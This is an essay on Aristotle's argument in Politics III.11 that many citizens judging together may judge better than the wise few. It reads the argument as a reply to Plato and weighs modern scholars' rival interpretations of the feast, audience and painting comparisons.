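# Aristotle's argument that the many can judge better than the wise few

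## What did Plato claim for the wise, and how does Aristotle answer?

In *Politics* III.11, Aristotle gives two reasons for not leaving the final say in a city to the wise alone. Many ordinary citizens judging together may judge better than a few excellent people, and the person who uses a thing may judge it better than the person who made it. Together, these reasons form one of the earliest surviving attempts to defend popular power on the ground that the people judge well, and not just that they have a right to a share.

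Aristotle (384–322 BCE) studied under Plato, who made the best-known case that the wise few judge better than the many. He joined Plato's school in Athens, the Academy, as a young man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Political Theory* (1998) dates his work on the *Politics* to 335–323 BCE, when he was again living in Athens, as a resident alien. It describes him as reacting critically to Plato's *Republic*, *Statesman* and *Laws* while borrowing a great deal from them.

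The city that Plato and Aristotle discuss is the *polis*, a small self-governing state such as Athens or Sparta. Its citizens were a minority of its residents, since women, slaves and foreigners had no part in government. But those citizens governed more directly than modern voters do. At Athens they attended the assembly and sat on the juries themselves, so the question of who should rule was partly about whether a shoemaker should help decide if the city went to war.

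The many (*plēthos*, "multitude", or *hoi polloi*) are the ordinary citizens taken as a body, none of whom need be outstanding. Aristotle compares them with the few best, a small group of individually excellent people. "Excellence" translates *aretē*, which older translations render as "virtue", and covers goodness of character as well as ability. Practical wisdom (*phronēsis*) is the ability to judge well what should be done. To be *kurion* in a city is to have authority there, meaning the final say.

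Scholars cite Aristotle by the pages of Immanuel Bekker's nineteenth-century Greek edition, so 1281b means the right-hand column of page 1281, which contains most of the argument about the many. They cite Plato by the pages of a sixteenth-century edition, each divided into sections a to e.

### Plato's case for the wise

Socrates, the main speaker in Plato's *Republic*, says that cities will have no rest from their troubles until philosophers become kings or kings take up philosophy in earnest (473c–d). He calls the idea paradoxical and expects people to laugh at it. He defines a philosopher as someone who knows what justice and goodness really are, and he compares guardians without that knowledge to blind men keeping watch.

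The reasoning behind the claim comes in pieces, in more than one dialogue. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Ruling is a skill, as medicine and navigation are, and it has better and worse answers.
2. Few people can acquire the skill, and no crowd can.
3. Where a skill exists, those who have it should direct those who lack it.
4. So the few who have the skill of ruling should rule.

Plato supports the claim that ruling is a skill with the image of a ship (488a–e). The shipowner is bigger and stronger than anyone else aboard, but slightly deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of navigation. Paul Shorey, who translated the dialogue, takes him to stand for the Athenian people. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, though none of them has studied steering. They insist that nobody can teach it and threaten to cut to pieces anyone who says otherwise. They drug the owner, eat the stores, and praise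 as a master navigator whoever is cleverest at getting the owner to hand over control. They call the one man aboard who could steer the ship a useless star-gazer.

Plato's *Statesman* argues that few people can learn the science of ruling (292e–293a). The leading speaker asks whether a multitude could acquire it, and his young companion says it could not. The companion also doubts that a hundred men, or even fifty, could do so in a city of a thousand. A city that size, he says, would never produce fifty first-rate draughts players by the standard of the other Greek cities, let alone fifty kings. The leading speaker concludes that they must look for right rule in one man, or two, or very few.

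In the same passage, Plato's speaker argues that those who have the skill should have the power. We call a man a doctor whether or not he has our consent to cut or burn us, and whether or not he follows the textbook, as long as he acts from knowledge and for our health. Likewise, whether a government is right depends on whether its rulers have real knowledge, not on whether they are rich or poor, follow written laws, or have willing subjects. The companion agrees with nearly all of this but finds government without laws hard to accept. Plato puts the conclusion more gently in the *Republic*, where he writes that the sick man goes to the doctor's door, and that whoever needs governing should likewise go to the door of the man who knows how to govern.

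The draughts comparison makes it plausible that few citizens would individually master the art of ruling. But Plato's speakers don't address whether a thousand citizens deliberating together might do as well as one master, and this omission matters for Aristotle's later argument.

### What Plato thought crowds do to judgement

Plato had a low opinion of what happens when citizens gather. When the multitude sit together in assemblies, courts, theatres or camps, he writes, they shout down some things and applaud others, both to excess, until the rocks echo (492b–c). He thinks no private teaching can help a young man withstand that noise, and the crowd punishes those it fails to sway with fines, loss of civic rights or death. The most gifted suffer the worst damage, since on Plato's account a bad upbringing leads a strong nature further wrong than a weak one. So, as he sees it, popular power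 also corrupts people who might have ruled well.

The passage that follows (493a–d) is about flattery. Plato compares the sophists, private teachers who took fees, to the keeper of a large and powerful beast. The keeper learns what soothes the animal, what enrages it, and which sounds it makes in which mood. He calls this knowledge wisdom, and applies the word "good" to whatever pleases the beast and "bad" to whatever annoys it, without knowing whether the labels are true. Plato extends the comparison to painting, music and politics, arguing that anyone who gives the crowd more authority over his work than he must will end up making what the crowd likes.

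In the *Laws*, Plato's long dialogue on legislation, the Athenian speaker describes how audiences came to judge music (700a–701b). Custom once kept hymns, dirges and other kinds of song strictly apart. Educated men heard a performance through in silence, and the rod kept children and the general crowd in order. Then poets who had talent but did not understand the rules mixed the kinds together and taught that the only standard of correctness in music is the pleasure of the listener, whether he is a good man or a bad one. Audiences began to think themselves judges, and aristocracy in music gave way to "theatrocracy", the speaker's word for rule by the audience. He says that people who believed themselves wise about songs soon believed themselves wise about everything, and went on to defy their rulers, their parents, the laws and finally their oaths.

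Plato gives no evidence for this chain of causes, and the step from noisy theatres to broken oaths is large. His standard for judging music is clearer. Earlier in the *Laws*, he concedes that music should please, but says the pleasure that counts is that of the best and most educated, above all that of the one man who surpasses everyone in excellence and education. A true judge, he says, does not take his verdict from the audience. Plato also requires anyone who judges a painting or a piece of music to have three kinds of knowledge, beginning with knowledge of the thing represented, and he expects the same critic to have all three.

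### Two earlier defenders of popular judgement

Greeks had defended the people's judgement before Aristotle, and Plato himself wrote one of the best defences, which he gave to the sophist Protagoras in the dialogue *Protagoras*. Socrates has just described an oddity of the Athenian assembly. When the citizens discuss building, they send for builders, and when they discuss ships, they send for shipwrights. If a layman tries to advise them, they laugh at him and shout until he gives up or the officers drag him away. Yet when they discuss how to run the city, a smith or a shoemaker may speak, and nobody asks who taught him.

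Protagoras answers with a myth. Early human beings had fire and the crafts but no civic art, and whenever they gathered in cities they wronged one another and scattered again. Zeus sent Hermes to bring them respect and a sense of right. Hermes asked whether to give these to only a few people, like the crafts, where one doctor is enough for many laymen, or to everybody. Zeus told him to give them to everybody, because cities could not exist if only a few had a share (322c–d). Protagoras concludes that the Athenians are therefore consistent when they want experts on shipbuilding but listen to anyone on matters of justice. He adds that people mock a man who falsely claims to play the flute, but think a man mad if he openly admits to being unjust.

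Protagoras directly denies that only a few people can acquire what ruling requires. He thinks the gift still needs training, and he sets out to prove that citizens learn it. But his claim is that each citizen, as an individual, has enough civic sense to be worth hearing.

The other defence is a single sentence in a speech that Thucydides reports in *History of the Peloponnesian War* (6.39). In 415 BCE, when rumours of an Athenian invasion reached the Sicilian city of Syracuse, the popular leader Athenagoras told his opponents that the rich are the best guardians of property, the wise are the best counsellors, and the many are the best judges of a matter once they have heard it discussed. This attractive division of labour gives each group, including the wise, a place in a democracy. But Athenagoras gives no reason for thinking that the many judge best, and the occasion does little to support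 him. Another speaker, Hermocrates, had just warned the city, correctly, that the Athenians were already at sea. Few believed him, and Athenagoras himself was inclined to think the story was false.

### The question in *Politics* III.10

By the tenth chapter of Book III of the Politics, Aristotle has sorted constitutions into six kinds, according to whether one person, a few or many rule, and whether they rule for the common good or their own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he undoubtedly adapted this scheme from Plato. The scheme does not settle who ought to have authority, and Aristotle now considers five candidates and finds problems with each: the multitude, the wealthy, the good, the one best man, and a tyrant.

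Aristotle argues that a decision is not just merely because the body with authority made it. Suppose the multitude have authority, and the poor use their numbers to divide up the property of the rich. If that is just, he asks, what would count as injustice? A majority that kept confiscating property would ruin the city, and justice does not ruin cities. If superior force made such a law just, it would also justify everything a tyrant does, since he too coerces people weaker than himself. And if the wealthy rule and plunder the people, their conduct is just only if the people's plundering was.

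Aristotle objects to rule by the good because it would leave everyone else without honour, not because he expects the good to steal or govern badly. Offices are a city's honours, and if the same people always hold them, the rest never receive any. Giving authority to the one best man is worse, because it leaves out even more people. A few chapters earlier, Aristotle quotes Homer's phrase about a "dishonored stranger" and remarks that a man excluded from the city's honours is no better than an alien.

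This objection holds even if Plato is right about knowledge. A patient loses no standing by following a doctor's orders, but a citizen who may never hold any office loses part of what it is to be a citizen. In III.11 Aristotle adds a practical objection, that a city that keeps many poor men out of office will be full of enemies. But someone convinced that only the wise can govern might accept these harms. To answer Plato on his own terms, Aristotle needs to show that the many can improve decisions.

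Aristotle considers giving authority to the law instead of a man, since any man is subject to passion. But laws can favour the rich or the poor just as rulers can, and then the same difficulties return.

### Aristotle's two arguments

The next chapter opens with the claim that the multitude should have authority rather than the few best. Aristotle first supports this with the pooling argument. Each of the many has some share of excellence and practical wisdom, and these shares combine when the many come together, like dishes at a feast to which many people contribute. Together they may therefore be better than the few best, although each is individually worse.

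Aristotle's second answer, the user argument, is that in some arts the maker is neither the only nor the best judge of the product, because people who lack the maker's skill can recognise a good result. The man who lives in a house judges it better than its builder, and citizens may likewise be fit to judge the officials who govern them.

Aristotle's two arguments answer different parts of Plato's case. In the pooling argument, he can grant that few citizens, perhaps none, would master the art of ruling on their own. He denies that this settles what they can do together, a question Plato did not address when he compared ruling to draughts. Protagoras, by contrast, thought each citizen competent enough to advise. In the user argument, Aristotle rejects the inference from skill to authority, because even if only experts can do the work, it does not follow that only they can judge it.

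Aristotle never names Plato in the chapter, so the case for reading it as a reply rests on its contents. The question of who should rule, the rival answer that a few outstanding people should, and the examples are all Plato's. In the objection to popular power that Aristotle describes, doctors should answer only to other doctors, and only people who know how to steer can choose a pilot rightly. Aristotle also says that the many judge music and poetry better than a single man does, since some appreciate one part and some another. This is close to the reverse of the *Laws*, where the ideal audience is one supremely educated man and a sound critic must have every kind of knowledge himself.

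Plato's translator Shorey adds two small pieces of evidence in his notes. He cites a report that Aristotle, in a work now lost, contradicted Plato's sentence about philosopher-kings. He also compares the painter of an ideally beautiful man at *Republic* 472d with a remark at *Politics* 1281b10 about painters who combine scattered beauties in one picture. Neither proves that Aristotle had Plato in mind when he wrote III.11, and any Greek arguing about expertise might have used doctors and pilots as examples. But taken together with the chapter's subject and Aristotle's years in the Academy, the overlap is hard to attribute to chance.

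Plato and Aristotle disagree most sharply about what happens when people gather. Plato thinks that people in a crowd become louder and easier to flatter, and that they worsen the judgement of anyone better who is present. Aristotle thinks that meeting together is what improves their judgement. He is cautious about this view, saying that it has difficulties but seems to contain some truth, and he doubts that it holds for every body of people.

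## How could many ordinary people judge better than a few excellent ones?

Aristotle argues for the many in fewer than twenty lines of Greek (1281a40–b15). He gives one premise and four comparisons, and explains very little. Readers still disagree about what the citizens combine when they meet. The answer matters because some things, such as money, add up across a group whatever its members do, and it is far from obvious that good judgement does.

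### The premise and the four comparisons

Aristotle claims only that the many *may* turn out better than the few best. Guyomarc’h (2022) points out in *Aristote et les conditions épistémiques de la démocratie* that Aristotle's verb means "it is possible". A few lines later, Aristotle concludes only that nothing prevents the claim from being true of some multitude, so one incompetent crowd does not refute him. The improvement also belongs only to the group, and joining the assembly does not make any individual member a better judge.

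Aristotle first contrasts a shared feast with one that a single man pays for. He then adds the premise that each of the many has some part (*morion*) of excellence and practical wisdom. Guyomarc'h finds support for this premise elsewhere in Aristotle. In the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle says that every person has something of his own to contribute to the truth (1216b31), and in the *Metaphysics* he says that small contributions to knowledge add up to something large.

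Having a "part" of excellence could mean having one virtue and lacking the rest, like a brave man with no self-control, or having a modest amount of every virtue. The political theorist Daniela Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle on the Virtue of the Multitude*, prefers the second sense but thinks that little depends on the choice. But the choice matters a good deal, because a group whose members each have a different virtue can be complete even though no member is, while a group whose members each have a little of every virtue only has more of what everyone already had.

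In his second comparison, Aristotle says that the many become like one man with many feet, hands and senses, and that the same goes for their character and thought. He returns to the image in III.16, where he reports the argument that it would be strange if one person saw better with two eyes than many people with many. He adds that kings already gain extra eyes, ears, hands and feet by appointing friends to share in ruling. Some followers of Leo Strauss, a twentieth-century political philosopher, find the many-limbed man so monstrous that they take the whole argument as a joke. Cammack suggests a more familiar model, heavy infantry, whose strength lay in fighting as one.

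Aristotle's third comparison, which he introduces with "that is why", is with the audience for music and poetry. Its members judge different parts of a work and together judge the whole.

Five Athenians at a tragedy might each be a good judge of a different part of it (plot, verse, song, dance or acting) and hopeless at judging the rest. A cultivated critic might judge all five parts fairly well. Aristotle claims that the five may judge the play better than the critic, but it is hard to explain how.

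Aristotle's fourth comparison is with a painting. He says an excellent man differs from each of the many as a beautiful person differs from a plain one, or a painting from real life. The painter combines features that in life are scattered among different people, though a real person's eye may be more beautiful than the painted one.

### Why the painting seems to help the other side

Benjamin Jowett's Victorian translation begins this sentence with "There is a similar combination of qualities in good men", which makes the painting sound like another example of the same point. The Greek begins with "but" (*alla*), which Hatzistavrou (2021), in *Aristotle on the Authority of the Many*, takes to mark a contrast. Aristotle has just explained how the many surpass the excellent man, and now he explains how the excellent man surpasses each of them, by combining in himself the qualities scattered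 among them.

Aristotle also concedes something to the many in this comparison. If an ordinary person's eye can be more beautiful than the painted one, then the excellent man need not be the best at anything. Risse (2001) gives this reading in *The Virtuous Group*, where the good man combines many strengths without reaching the maximum in each. In the theatre, the man who knows about plots may understand the plot better than the critic does, but only the critic makes all five judgements himself and so can weigh a weak chorus against a strong plot.

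This creates a problem for the other three comparisons, which give reasons to think that the group has all the parts. The painting comparison shows that having the parts isn't enough, since beautifully painted eyes and noses don't make a portrait until a painter combines them. Aristotle can say that the excellent man's qualities have already been combined, but he says only that the many come together.

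### Different dishes

On the most popular reading, the feast is a potluck, where each guest brings a different dish, and the many judge better because they bring different knowledge. Jeremy Waldron has done most to spread this view, though he says in *Aristotle's multitude* (2009) that he is deliberately exaggerating the passage's importance. His example is the Athenian debate about invading Sicily, where one citizen might know the coastline, another the Sicilian forces and a third the cost. Cammack observes that the Athenians were notorious for knowing little about Sicily, which weakens the example.

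The linguistic evidence that Aristotle meant a potluck is slight. He calls the feast *sumphorētos*, "brought together", from *sum* (together) and *pherō* (bring). The standard Greek dictionary gives "picnic", but Cammack objects that its editors inferred this from Aristotle's two uses of the word, the only surviving ones connected with dining. If so, citing the dictionary in support of the potluck is circular. Hatzistavrou, however, writes that the word, when applied to common meals, mostly refers to contributions of different dishes. A better clue comes from III.15, where Aristotle repeats the comparison and contrasts the shared feast with one that is "single and simple" (*haplēs*), which suggests a meal without variety. But Melissa Lane, whose 2013 essay on the passage is discussed by Hatzistavrou, thinks "simple" describes the person paying, not the menu.

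Cammack also doubts that Greeks held potlucks. She finds plenty of evidence for communal dining but none that guests brought dishes of their own choosing. A wife or slave would have had to cook the dish, and a host who asked guests to supply the food would have violated the sacred duty of hospitality. The dishes would also have varied little, since most people lived on bread, olive oil, garlic, figs and wild greens, with a little cheese, meat or fish. Aristotle himself criticised the Spartans for making even poor citizens contribute to the common meals, and preferred the Cretan system, which used public funds.

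All this makes a picnic unlikely, but it counts less against the idea that people contributed different things. Ten men could supply a feast together, one sending an ox and another the wine, without anyone bringing a cooked dish.

The argument also requires variety to improve the meal, which it doesn't always do, since fifteen bad dishes are worse than three good ones. Hatzistavrou therefore adds some conditions. Both feasts must leave nobody hungry and serve similar numbers and kinds of diners, and there must be an independent standard of taste and health for judging which is better. Under these conditions, variety makes a meal more likely to meet the standard. Likewise, five opinions about a play are useful only if each person understands the part he is judging.

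The best evidence for this reading is the audience, since Aristotle says that different people judge different parts. The key clause has no verb in the Greek, however, and literally reads "some a certain part, others another, and everyone the whole". Jowett supplied "understand", and other translators "appreciate". Cammack would carry over "bring" from the feast, so that each spectator brings a part of *excellence* to the theatre. Hatzistavrou is surely right to reply that a reader would naturally take the missing verb from the sentence just before, where it is "judge", and not from the feast seven lines earlier. The five spectators therefore judge different parts of the play, and the comparison depends on their variety.

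### More of the same

Cammack and Lane separately argue that the many bring more of the same thing, as sponsors do when they share a cost. Their strongest evidence is that Aristotle contrasts the shared feast with one "from a single purse" (*ek mias dapanēs*). *Dapanē* means expense, and he could easily have written "from a single cook" if he had been thinking about recipes.

Cammack builds a historical case around this phrase. Aristotle's verb for providing the dinner, *chorēgeō*, comes from the word for the rich citizen who paid for a chorus at a festival. In III.15 he calls the feast a *hestiasis*, which at Athens could mean a dinner that a wealthy man gave for his whole tribe. The citizen body was divided into ten tribes of several thousand members each. In the fourth century BCE the Athenians began to split such costs among panels of moderately rich men, for the war tax from 378/7 and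 for warships from 358. In 355 Demosthenes suggested a similar plan for festivals. If panels paid for tribal dinners too, a feast with many sponsors would have been a bigger feast, with more animals to sacrifice and more meat. The meat would have been a strong attraction in a city where poorer households may have got 70 to 75 per cent of their calories from grain.

No surviving source records a jointly funded tribal dinner, which is a weak point in this interpretation. The historian Mogens Hansen thinks one man always paid, and Cammack claims only that the evidence doesn't rule out a later change. Hatzistavrou adds that *hestiasis* can mean any meal.

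Christopher Bobonich, whose 2015 essay Hatzistavrou reports, also objects to the idea that spending makes a feast good. He calls it un-Aristotelian, because expense isn't part of what makes a meal a meal, and contrary to common sense, because diners care about the spending per head. If ten sponsors give 100 drachmas each to feed a thousand guests, they spend 1,000 drachmas, or one drachma a guest. A host who spends 200 drachmas on twenty guests spends ten a guest. Most people would rather go to the second feast, even though the first costs five times as much.

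Hatzistavrou repairs the reading by keeping the number of guests fixed. More money then buys more food for each guest, so there are second helpings, and nobody goes hungry if the cook burns a dish. But it is hard to find anything in politics that corresponds to second helpings. If they mean that the many consider more reasons, the argument depends on variety again. The remaining advantage is protection against mistakes, since a large group may consider the same reasons as the excellent man but make fewer errors.

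Large numbers have a real advantage, which Aristotle mentions in *Politics* III.15. He says that a large quantity of water is harder to spoil than a small one, and that a great number of people will hardly all fly into a passion at the same moment. In the theatre, if one spectator dozes through a chorus and another dislikes the poet, the rest make up for them. But numbers alone won't help the audience notice a fault in the verse that none of them can hear.

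Risse uses the term "accumulation argument" for any argument that credits a group with a property because its members have shares of it. Some of these arguments simply add up the shares, as with Risse's examples of wealth, votes and military power. Ten men with 100 drachmas each own 1,000 drachmas between them, even if they have never met. Other properties, such as practical wisdom, don't simply add up, just as ten people who each play chess a little don't together play like a grandmaster. Risse finds these cases more interesting because they require an explanation of how the individual shares produce the property in the group.

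Aristotle doesn't always distinguish qualities that add up across people from qualities that may not. In III.13 he lets the many claim that, taken together, they are "stronger and richer and better" than the few. Strength and wealth can plausibly be added, but "better" needs a separate argument. Elsewhere he is more careful. He objects that the city in Plato's *Republic* cannot be happy if its guardians are not, which implies that a whole's happiness depends on the condition of its parts. Risse, who takes this example from Eckart Schütrumpf, concludes that accumulation makes sense only if the individuals already have some tendency towards the property. Aristotle's premise that each of the many has a part of wisdom meets this condition, but it leaves open how the parts combine. Risse complains that earlier interpreters, including Waldron, don't explain what happens in the assembly to make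 virtue and wisdom appear "out of nowhere".

If virtue did add up like money, vice might too. W. L. Newman, who edited the *Politics* in the nineteenth century, objected that Aristotle forgets that people pool their bad qualities along with their good ones. Cammack answers that people become better in company, and that courage shows this most clearly. Men fight more bravely beside others because they want to impress them and fear disgrace, and a citizen too awed to condemn a general on his own may dare to do it with hundreds of others. Aristotle does say in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that good activity is easier to keep up with other people than alone.

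Cammack's answer explains why a group might act more firmly, but it does little to explain why the group would judge more accurately, since a bolder jury is not necessarily better informed. Shame and rivalry also push people towards whatever those around them admire, which was Plato's worry about the young man in the roaring theatre. Cammack accepts that the benefit depends on members who already have some virtue. She is right that Aristotle means character as well as knowledge, which the potluck reading tends to leave out. Character matters because even a spectator who knows all about verse can't be trusted to judge it fairly if he has taken a bribe.

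### More experience, less understanding

Hatzistavrou starts from the painting, which is hard to fit into the other readings. He argues that the excellent man has understanding, which none of the many has. In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle distinguishes people who know from experience what works from people who know why it works. Someone with medical experience may pick the right treatment for a patient because he has seen similar cases. A doctor who understands medicine can also explain what those cases have in common and why the treatment cures them. On Hatzistavrou's reading, the few best understand the city's laws and how those laws preserve its constitution. The many, whom he takes to be mainly citizen soldiers, lack this understanding even as a group, but together they have more experience.

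His example is a decision about war with a neighbouring city. One citizen has a better idea than the excellent man of how strong their own army is. A second knows how to improve it, and a third has seen the neighbour's army. None of them could give a theory of the city's interests. For their combined judgement to beat the excellent man's, Hatzistavrou thinks that four things must be true:

1. For each part of the policy, some of the many judge that part better than the excellent man does.
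2. Each of the many bases his verdict on the whole policy on the part that he judges best.
3. Between them, they cover every part.
4. They all aim at the good of the city.

The same conditions apply in the theatre. The plot expert must know more about plots than the critic does, and must vote on the plot rather than on his poorly informed views about dancing. Each of the play's five parts needs someone who can judge it. Everyone must also want the best play to win, even if a relative wrote one of the others.

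This reading fits the text better than the other two. It explains how the many can be better together while each remains worse, and why Aristotle writes "but" before he mentions the painting. It also fits III.15, where Aristotle compares the multitude's judgement with the best man's only on particular matters that the law cannot settle, and leaves lawmaking to the best man. Hatzistavrou adds that, for Aristotle, practical wisdom depends more on getting particular cases right than on knowing general truths, because action always concerns particulars.

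This reading has weaknesses, however. Aristotle never mentions experience in these lines, so Hatzistavrou has to take it from other works. The reading also reduces character, which Aristotle names alongside practical wisdom, to the requirement that citizens mean well. And the second condition is hard to meet, because people who know one thing well often hold firm opinions about everything else, as Plato complained of theatre audiences in the *Laws*. Hatzistavrou replies that Aristotle may have believed that people do tend to focus on what they know, or may have thought that citizens with some practical wisdom know their own limits. Both are possible, but Aristotle doesn't commit himself to either.

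In *Aristotle's "Certain Kind of Multitude"* (2015), Kevin Cherry instead identifies the citizens' share of wisdom with *sunesis*, usually translated as "comprehension", and argues that military service helps citizens acquire it. Jean-Marc Narbonne, whose book Guyomarc'h reviews, thinks that Aristotle combines quantity and variety, so that a group has both more people and more kinds of contribution. That seems sensible, since Aristotle's example of the single purse is about amounts, his example of the audience is about differences, and he may have seen no conflict between them. But only variety explains how a group could notice something that the excellent man has missed altogether, and the claim that the many judge *better* than he does depends more on this than on protection against slips.

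### Do they talk?

Aristotle says that the many are better when they "come together", which could mean that they discuss the matter or only that they vote. Waldron thinks it means discussion, in which each citizen's view helps clarify the others and the group reaches a position better than any that went into it. Two passages in Aristotle give this reading some support. In Book IV (1298b20), which Guyomarc’h cites, he says that people deliberate better when all deliberate in common. Just before he repeats the feast comparison in III.15, he also mentions assemblies that meet, deliberate and decide.

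Cammack brings three arguments against the view that the many judge better because they talk together. First, Aristotle goes on to give the many elections, audits of officials and court cases, and as far as anyone knows, the people who decided these did not make speeches to one another beforehand. Second, Aristotle himself reports that most lawgivers forbade jurors to confer. Third, Aristotle worries that his reasoning "would equally hold about brutes". He thought that animals lack speech, so the worry could not have arisen if speech had been essential to the reasoning.

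The first two points are strong. The third is less secure, because Aristotle raises the case of the brutes as an absurdity, and part of the absurdity might be that brutes cannot reason together. Hatzistavrou also rejects discussion. If citizens talked until they could all explain and defend the policy they had chosen, he argues, each would gain the understanding that only the excellent man has in the painting comparison, and they would be better individually as well. He also points out that Aristotle says people with mere experience cannot teach, which would make them poor debaters. These objections assume a very demanding kind of discussion, because a sailor can tell the assembly that the enemy has two hundred ships without having a theory of the city's interests.

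The word "deliberate" does not settle the question either. Cammack (2019), in *Deliberation in Ancient Greek Assemblies*, argues that Greek writers distinguished deliberating from speaking. The few who addressed the assembly "advised", while the many who listened "deliberated", meaning that they thought the matter over silently and then voted. If Aristotle meant this, his citizens came together much as an audience does, each hearing the same speeches and making up his own mind.

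### From five judgements to one verdict

Suppose the five spectators must choose between two plays in the best possible case for the many. Each judges his own part with perfect accuracy, votes on that part alone and wants the better play to win. The critic gets every mark wrong by one point. The marks are invented and out of ten, and all five parts count equally.

| Part | True marks: Play A | True marks: Play B | Vote of the spectator who knows this part | Critic's marks: Play A | Critic's marks: Play B |
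|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | 9 | 5 | A | 8 | 6 |
| Verse | 9 | 5 | A | 8 | 6 |
| Song | 5 | 6 | B | 6 | 5 |
| Dance | 5 | 6 | B | 6 | 5 |
| Acting | 5 | 6 | B | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 33 | 28 | B wins, 3–2 | 34 | 27 |

The spectators give the prize to Play B even though Play A is better by five marks and none of them has made a mistake. Three saw a small advantage for B, two saw a large advantage for A, and a show of hands counts small and large advantages equally. The critic judges each part less accurately than the spectator who knows it, and he is wrong about which play has the better song, dance and acting. He still picks the right play because he can weigh the parts against each other.

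The example proves that the many can satisfy all four of Hatzistavrou's conditions and still choose wrongly, because they can cover the whole between them without judging it as a whole. It doesn't prove that they usually fail, since different marks would have produced the right choice.

The five could do better by reporting marks instead of voting, because somebody could then add up the marks and announce the result, 33 to 28. But they would all have to use the same scale, and somebody would have to decide that dancing counts for as much as plot, which none of the five is equipped to do. Talking might also help, since the plot expert could tell the others that A's plot is far superior. But the others know nothing about plots, so they would have to take his word, and they can't easily tell an expert from a man who is merely confident.

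*Political Phantasies* (2022), an article on Aristotle's theory of imagination (*phantasia*), offers a different account of how the many become one, tying their capacity to act together to a single mental picture they all share. That might explain how a crowd comes to move like one man with many feet, but not why the picture would be accurate. A crowd can share a false picture just as easily, as the Syracusans did when they refused to believe the Athenian fleet was coming.

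Guyomarc'h finds the same gap in Aristotle's own method of inquiry. Aristotle often begins by collecting the opinions of ordinary people and experts, on the principle that they are unlikely to be wholly mistaken. But someone trained in the subject still has to sift these opinions, because they never become a science on their own. If politics works in the same way, the many supply the opinions and an excellent man forms a judgement from them, which is much less than Aristotle claimed for the many. Guyomarc'h responds that political judgement differs from science, and that the explanation must lie in how citizens act and decide together. Hatzistavrou admits that the text doesn't give this explanation. He writes that some parts of a policy matter more than others, and that we can't tell whether Aristotle wanted the whole assembly or a smaller council of excellent men to settle their order of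 importance.

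## Which people does Aristotle mean, and what power does he give them?

Aristotle limits the pooling argument immediately after making it (1281b15–21). He says it is unclear whether the many in every people and every multitude could surpass the few best. He swears by Zeus that in some cases they plainly could not, since the same reasoning would then apply to beasts, and he asks how some people differ from beasts. So he makes the claim only for some multitudes.

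Aristotle's argument depends on the members of the crowd having some excellence or practical wisdom to contribute. If extra limbs and senses were enough, a herd of oxen would judge better than a statesman. The herd fails because no ox has either quality, and a human crowd without them would fail for the same reason, whatever its size. Later in the chapter, Aristotle repeats the condition by requiring that the people not be "utterly degraded", in Jowett's translation, though the Greek is closer to "slavish".

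Aristotle does not say who passes this test, and he had a low opinion of most working people. In III.5 he writes that nobody can practise virtue while living the life of a mechanic or labourer, and that the best city will not make such men citizens. If he meant this strictly, the shoemaker whom Protagoras wanted the assembly to hear might have nothing to contribute to the group's judgment.

### Soldiers or the poor?

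Hatzistavrou thinks that Aristotle means the citizen-soldiers of a polity. Polity, in which a large body of citizens rules, is one of Aristotle's three correct constitutions. Its corrupt counterpart is democracy, in which the poor rule for their own benefit. In III.7 Aristotle says that a large number of people can hardly master every excellence but can master military excellence. The citizens of a polity are therefore the men who own arms. At Athens this would have meant the hoplites, who could afford heavy infantry armour, and would have left out the poorest class.

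Hatzistavrou reaches this answer by asking who the "few best" are. He rules out the godlike men whom Aristotle would make kings. Such men stand above the law, so a multitude that surpassed them would stand above it too, but Aristotle keeps the multitude under the law. He also rules out true aristocrats, who have every excellence. A multitude that surpassed them would have a better constitution than aristocracy, but Aristotle ranks only kingship higher. That leaves the best men in a polity, who are outstanding only by the standards of their fellow soldiers.

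On this reading Aristotle claims much less than he seems to. Plato wanted to give power to people who know what justice is, and showing that ordinary soldiers may together judge better than the best soldiers among them does not answer him. But Hatzistavrou's argument by elimination works only if Aristotle had his ranking of constitutions firmly in mind while testing an opinion that he admits has difficulties. The ranking is also open to dispute. Paula Gottlieb, whom Hatzistavrou answers in a note, thinks that Aristotle prefers polity to aristocracy in the *Politics*. When Aristotle raised the question in III.10, he asked about "the good" and "the one best man" without suggesting that they were good only by local standards.

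Cherry also focuses on soldiers, but he concentrates on what they could contribute. He argues that military service develops their part of virtue as well as their comprehension (*sunesis*). In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that practical wisdom gives orders, while comprehension only judges what someone else says. Comprehension therefore suits a citizen who votes after listening to speeches, or who hears generals account for their conduct. Cherry adds that Aristotle saw dangers in military virtue and wanted a better version than Sparta's. In Book II of the *Politics*, Aristotle complains that the Spartans trained only for war and declined once they had won an empire, because they did not know how to live at peace.

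Both men could be right about the start of the chapter without being right about all of it. Woods (2017), in *Aristotle's Many Multitudes And Their Powers*, argues that Aristotle discusses different multitudes at different points. On this reading, the people in the opening argument form a polity, while those in the practical part of the chapter are a moderating force in a city that need not be a democracy. According to Woods, Aristotle's concern is that no group should hold power alone.

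The text gives this view some support. After his remark about the beasts, Aristotle asks what power the mass of free citizens should have, and he describes them as people who are "not rich and have no personal merit". That would be an odd description of accomplished soldiers. Hatzistavrou agrees that the citizens Aristotle means are mainly the poor.

Yet Aristotle himself connects the two groups, saying that his argument about the many also solves the problem of what power to give the free citizens. When he later defends their right to choose and check officials, he repeats that people who individually judge worse than the experts may judge as well or better together. He could hardly say this if the argument applied only to men in armour. Perhaps he thought that any multitude gains something by judging together, provided its members are not slavish, and that a better multitude deserves more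 power. He never says so, but it would explain why he offers the poor less than he seems to promise at the start of the chapter.

Whether Aristotle means soldiers or the poor may matter less in practice than it seems. Lockwood's *In Praise of Solon* compares polity with the most moderate of Aristotle's four kinds of democracy, in which farmers predominate. Both constitutions follow the law, set a property requirement for office and let the poor sit on juries.

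### Election and audit, but not office

Aristotle thinks it is dangerous to let the free poor share the highest offices, because their folly will lead them into error and their dishonesty into crime. He thinks it is also dangerous to shut them out, because that would make enemies of them. He would therefore let them take part in deliberating and judging. For this reason, he says, Solon and some other lawgivers let the people elect officials and call them to account, but did not let them hold office alone (1281b31–34).

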